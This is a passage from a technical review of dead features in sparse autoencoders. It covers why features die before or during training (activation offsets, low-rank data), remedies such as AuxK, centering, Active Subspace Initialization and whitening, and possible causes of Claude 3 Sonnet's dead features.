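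The medical search experiment tested more directly whether revived features are useful. Bouchacourt and Brison found that AuxK revived more than a quarter of the dictionary without measurably improving search. It made no difference to search quality on the collection they had trained on. On five other collections, at two values of k, it made results worse in three of ten comparisons and left the other seven about the same. The largest drop was from 39.6 to 33.1 on a 100-point scale. Search is only one use of features, and this dictionary was small and trained on text embeddings, so the result may not hold for other uses or for language-model activations.

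Artificial data allow a stricter check because the true concepts are known. Matching Pursuit, one of the designs in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, picks features one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what remains of the input. It never had a dead feature and had the lowest reconstruction error of all the designs, but its features matched the true concepts poorly.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modeled one way live features could be wasted. Some concepts may need several dimensions instead of a single direction. When they trained small autoencoders on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added features, each covering a shorter arc. Dozens of live features could therefore end up representing the same concept.

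In their model the i-th most common concept occurs with a probability proportional to i^−(1+α), and n features reduce the loss on a concept in proportion to n^−β. Training puts each feature where it lowers the total loss most. If α is smaller than β, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the number of features N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

and a shrinking share of the features finds anything new. In one simulation only the most common concept was multi-dimensional, yet a dictionary of 100 million features found just 3 million concepts.

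Michaud and colleagues left open whether real autoencoders behave like this. Anthropic's finding that coverage of rare concepts depends on the number of live features doesn't rule it out. In the model, the frequency a concept needs to get a feature falls as N^−(1+α) in the good case and N^−(1+β) in the bad one. If α or β, whichever applies, is small, the result is close to the 1/N pattern that Anthropic saw.

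The same paper also provides the best evidence against the bad case. On hollow spheres of higher dimension, the loss was still falling at 10,000 features. But when the points also varied in their distance from the center, as features in real networks vary in strength, the loss leveled off at about two features per dimension. Michaud and colleagues considered this setting more realistic. Leveling off that early would leave most of a large dictionary free for other concepts.

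## Features that are dead before training starts, 2025 to 2026

Resampling, ghost grads and AuxK all treat dead features as a problem that arises during training. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found that on some models, most autoencoder features are dead before training begins. They trained autoencoders with the same design, settings and auxiliary losses on a range of models. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within the protein model ESM3, the share ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. Since the autoencoders were the same, the difference had to come from the activations.

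### A constant offset

In layers with many dead features, a few dimensions of the activation vector have large values that hardly change from token to token. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A feature whose encoder vector has a weight of 0.01 on that dimension gets +10 from it on every input, so it always fires. A feature with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires.

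In general, let μ be the average activation. The biases start at zero, so the pre-activation of feature i at the start of training is

zᵢ = eᵢ · x = eᵢ · μ + eᵢ · (x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input, and only the second responds to what the input contains. Their relative size depends on

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ is the vector of each dimension's standard deviation. Anthropic had suggested in February 2024 that constant inputs can act as an extra negative bias, but in that account training built up the weights responsible. When γ is large, random initial weights are enough.

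### Two ways to start dead

If the encoder vectors are random vectors of length one in a space of D dimensions, the constant term is roughly normally distributed across features, with a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√D. The varying term has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√D across inputs. Over N inputs, its largest value is about C standard deviations, where

C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Simon and colleagues counted dead features on 100,000 inputs, for which C is 4.26. A feature is below zero on every input if its constant term is lower than −C‖σ‖/√D. Dividing by ‖μ‖/√D gives the expected share of such features:

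P(always below zero) = Φ(−C/γ)

The number of dimensions cancels out. As γ grows, the share approaches 50%, because half of all random vectors point away from the mean.

Under TopK, a feature can also be positive on some inputs but never rank among the k largest. When γ is large, the constant terms differ so much between features that the ranking hardly changes from one input to the next. A feature then has to clear a nearly fixed bar, which depends on k and on the number of features n:

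P(never in the top k) ≈ Φ(tₖ − C/γ), with tₖ = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

The share of dead features includes those that are always below zero. As γ grows, this share approaches 1 − k/n, the value at which the same k features fire on every input.

For γ = 5, k = 64 and n = 8,192, C/γ is 0.85 and tₖ is 2.42. The first formula gives Φ(−0.85), so about 20% of the features are always below zero. The second gives Φ(1.57), so about 94% start dead, including that 20%. The other 74% are sometimes positive but never rank in the top 64.

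Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on 454 combinations of model and layer, from 19 models of language, images, proteins and DNA. The rank correlation between γ and the share of features dead at the start was 0.82 when dead meant staying below zero and 0.89 when it meant staying outside the top k. These correlations show that a higher γ goes with more dead features, but not that the predicted percentages are right. Some predictions were close. For AlphaFold3, which has a γ of about 15, the second formula predicts 98% dead features, and about 98% started dead. In some ESM3 layers, the first formula predicted too many dead features, because rare extreme activations lifted features above zero. The evidence that γ causes dead features comes from artificial data, where the team set γ directly and the number of dead features rose with it.

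The team rescaled every token's activation to the same length before computing γ, since a token's length doesn't affect which features rank highest on it. The rescaling matters because, without it, layers of the image model DINOv3-7B with a higher γ tended to have fewer dead features.

### Why training is slow to revive them

In Simon and colleagues' autoencoders, the encoder subtracts a shared bias b from the input. The constant term disappears once b learns the mean, but b learns it slowly.

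The team tracked the process on artificial data with γ = 20. Features that were positive but outranked revived within about 200,000 steps. At first, the features most aligned with the mean fire on every input and learn to reconstruct it. Their activations then shrink, so the other features need less activation to be selected. This happened even when the team froze b.

Features that are always below zero can become active only if b changes. When the team froze b, all of these features stayed dead. When b was free to learn, it came within about 1% of the mean in 200,000 steps at γ = 5 or less. After two million steps, it had covered about 90% of the distance at γ = 20 but only 50% to 70% at γ = 30 or more, where 75% to 90% of features were still dead.

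There are two reasons b is slow to reach the mean. An encoder weight's gradient grows with the size of its input, so the weights on a large dimension learn quickly, but b's gradient does not grow in this way. Also, once the live features reconstruct the mean, little residual is left to push b towards it. When the team froze everything except b, b came within 1% of the mean in 120,000 steps. In normal training, b had covered only 87% of the distance after a million steps.

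AuxK doesn't solve this, because it gives no gradient to features below zero and did not make b learn noticeably faster. It did, however, prevent new deaths. As the features aligned with the mean shrink, they make room in the top k for outranked features, but some features also fall below zero. At γ = 20 without AuxK, about one feature fell below zero for every two outranked features that revived. AuxK kept nearly all outranked features from falling below zero by giving them a gradient while they were still positive. At γ = 30, AuxK no longer prevented this, and most of the features below zero had started there.

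### Centering the data

The remedy is to start b at the mean instead of zero, which removes the constant term immediately and adds no computation during training. Bricken and colleagues started b at the center of the data in 2023, but Anthropic stopped doing so in its April 2024 recipe. OpenAI did center its data, but said only that this helped training. Centering is therefore another uncontrolled difference between OpenAI's autoencoder, which had 7% dead features, and Anthropic's, which had 65%.

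On a middle layer of ESM3, where γ is about 8, about 75% of features were dead after training when no remedy was used. AuxK reduced this to about 25%, and centering kept it near zero throughout training.

The surviving features were also more useful. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 biological concepts from a protein database had a feature that detected them with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.7.

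| Features | Concepts found without centering | Concepts found with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centered dictionary of 2,048 features found 100 concepts, while an uncentered one four times as large found 73. This result is more encouraging than the medical search experiment, in which AuxK revived many features without improving the results. However, the table does not compare centering with AuxK, and the team had chosen concepts that were already detectable in a related protein model.

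The choice of center can matter because, in 4 of the 19 models, a few tokens with extreme activations pull the average far from the typical token. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT-Large, 35% of features started dead without centering, and 88% did after subtracting the average. None started dead after subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Simon and colleagues recommend the geometric median for this reason.

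Anthropic's January 2025 recipe handles the offset differently, by setting each feature's starting bias so that all features fire at the same rate. This cancels the constant term for each feature. Anthropic thought this step was important for avoiding dead features, but did not give the mean as the reason.

### Data that vary in only a few directions

Centering left most features dead in the middle layer of Evo1, a model of DNA. It reduced the share of features dead at the start of training from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. Four of the 4,096 principal directions in Evo1's activations account for 99% of the variance. The features most aligned with those directions have the largest pre-activations on every input, so most others never reach the top k.

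Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, had already linked dead features to a milder form of this problem. They measured how many directions the activations really use with the effective rank,

exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the spread of the centered data along the j-th principal direction, as a share of the total over all directions. If the spread is equal in all 4,096 directions, the effective rank is 4,096; if the data vary along only one, it is 1. The outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, had an effective rank of about 60% of the maximum, compared with about 90% for the residual stream. In a published set of autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, the activations with a lower effective rank had more dead features.

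Wang and colleagues proposed Active Subspace Initialization, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, typically the top 768 of 4,096, and projects random decoder vectors onto them. It then copies the decoder vectors into the encoder, as in tied initialization. On one attention layer, with k = 50, about 16,000 of 32,768 features were dead with no remedy, compared with 55 with AuxK and 4 with the new initialization.

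At a million features, the new initialization left more features dead than AuxK did, but it reconstructed the activations better. Wang and colleagues concluded that the features AuxK revives contribute little to reconstruction. They also had to change the optimizer to reduce dead features from 87% to below 1%. Adam, the usual optimizer, sizes each update using running averages of past gradients. These averages go out of date while a feature is silent, so the update when it next fires can be large enough to silence it again. SparseAdam doesn't change the averages or the weights until the feature has a gradient again.

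Wang and colleagues left open whether low rank causes features to die. Simon and colleagues found stronger evidence that it does. As they gradually evened out the variance of Evo1's activations across directions, the share of features dead at the start fell steadily from 73% to zero. Active Subspace Initialization helped little on Evo1, where it worked only with one or two directions, which puts every feature on the same line or plane.

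Whitening, which makes the variance equal in every direction, left no features dead at the start in any of the 19 models. But it makes directions with little variance, some of which may be noise, count as much as the important ones. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) measured this trade-off on two language models. With ReLU autoencoders, whitening raised the average accuracy of classifying texts by a single feature from 76% to 81%, but lowered the share of variance the autoencoders explained from 81% to 77%.

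### Could this explain the Sonnet result?

The April 2024 recipe, which Anthropic probably used for Claude 3 Sonnet, multiplies the data by a constant but doesn't center them, so γ stays the same. An off-center mean is therefore a possible cause of Sonnet's dead features, but nobody has published Sonnet's γ or tested centering on Sonnet.

It doesn't readily explain why the share of dead features rose with dictionary size, from 2% to 35% to 65%. Templeton and colleagues trained all three dictionaries on the same layer, so γ was the same. They used ReLU, so only the first formula applies, and its value doesn't depend on the number of features and can't exceed 50%.

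The Sonnet encoder doesn't subtract a shared bias, so a feature that starts below zero on every input can't recover. Only about 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead at the end of training, so no more than about 2% can have started dead. If Anthropic initialized all three dictionaries alike, the same limit should apply to the larger two, and nearly all of their dead features must have died during training.

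The mean could still have contributed at that stage. Features aligned with it fire on almost every token at first, and under the April recipe, the wider the dictionary, the more their combined output overshoots the input. Training then has to push these features down, and some could stay below zero permanently. Nobody has tested this in a large dictionary. Centering would also not stop an L1 penalty from killing features. Simon and colleagues used centered data from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 and started with no dead features, but a strong penalty still killed about 80% of the features.

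Language models also seem to have less extreme offsets than protein models. Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders without dead features on every language model they tried, although their standard dictionary had 8,192 features, about 4,000 times fewer than Sonnet's largest. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives a rough idea of the offset in Gemma-2 by averaging the activations for each token in the vocabulary. In deeper layers, the overall mean is about 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as the typical distance from it to one of these averages. This ratio ignores how activations for the same token vary with context, so it isn't γ, but including that variation would probably lower it. Even at γ = 1.7, the first formula gives only about 0.1% of features dead in a sample of ten million tokens.

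The closest parallel to Sonnet's pattern comes from Wang and colleagues. They trained TopK autoencoders of three sizes on the residual stream in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, with these shares of dead features:

| Active features per token | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 27% | 46% | 61% |
| 64 | 1.7% | 8.0% | 19% |
| 128 | 0.07% | 0.12% | 0.44% |

Low rank is an unlikely explanation, because the effective rank was 88% of the maximum and Active Subspace Initialization brought little improvement. A later layer with almost the same effective rank never had more than 1.4% dead features. The mean may have contributed, since the biases started at zero and the formula for TopK predicts more dead features in a wider dictionary if k stays the same. But every autoencoder trained on 800 million tokens, so the wider ones also had less data per feature, and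 the experiment can't separate the two effects.
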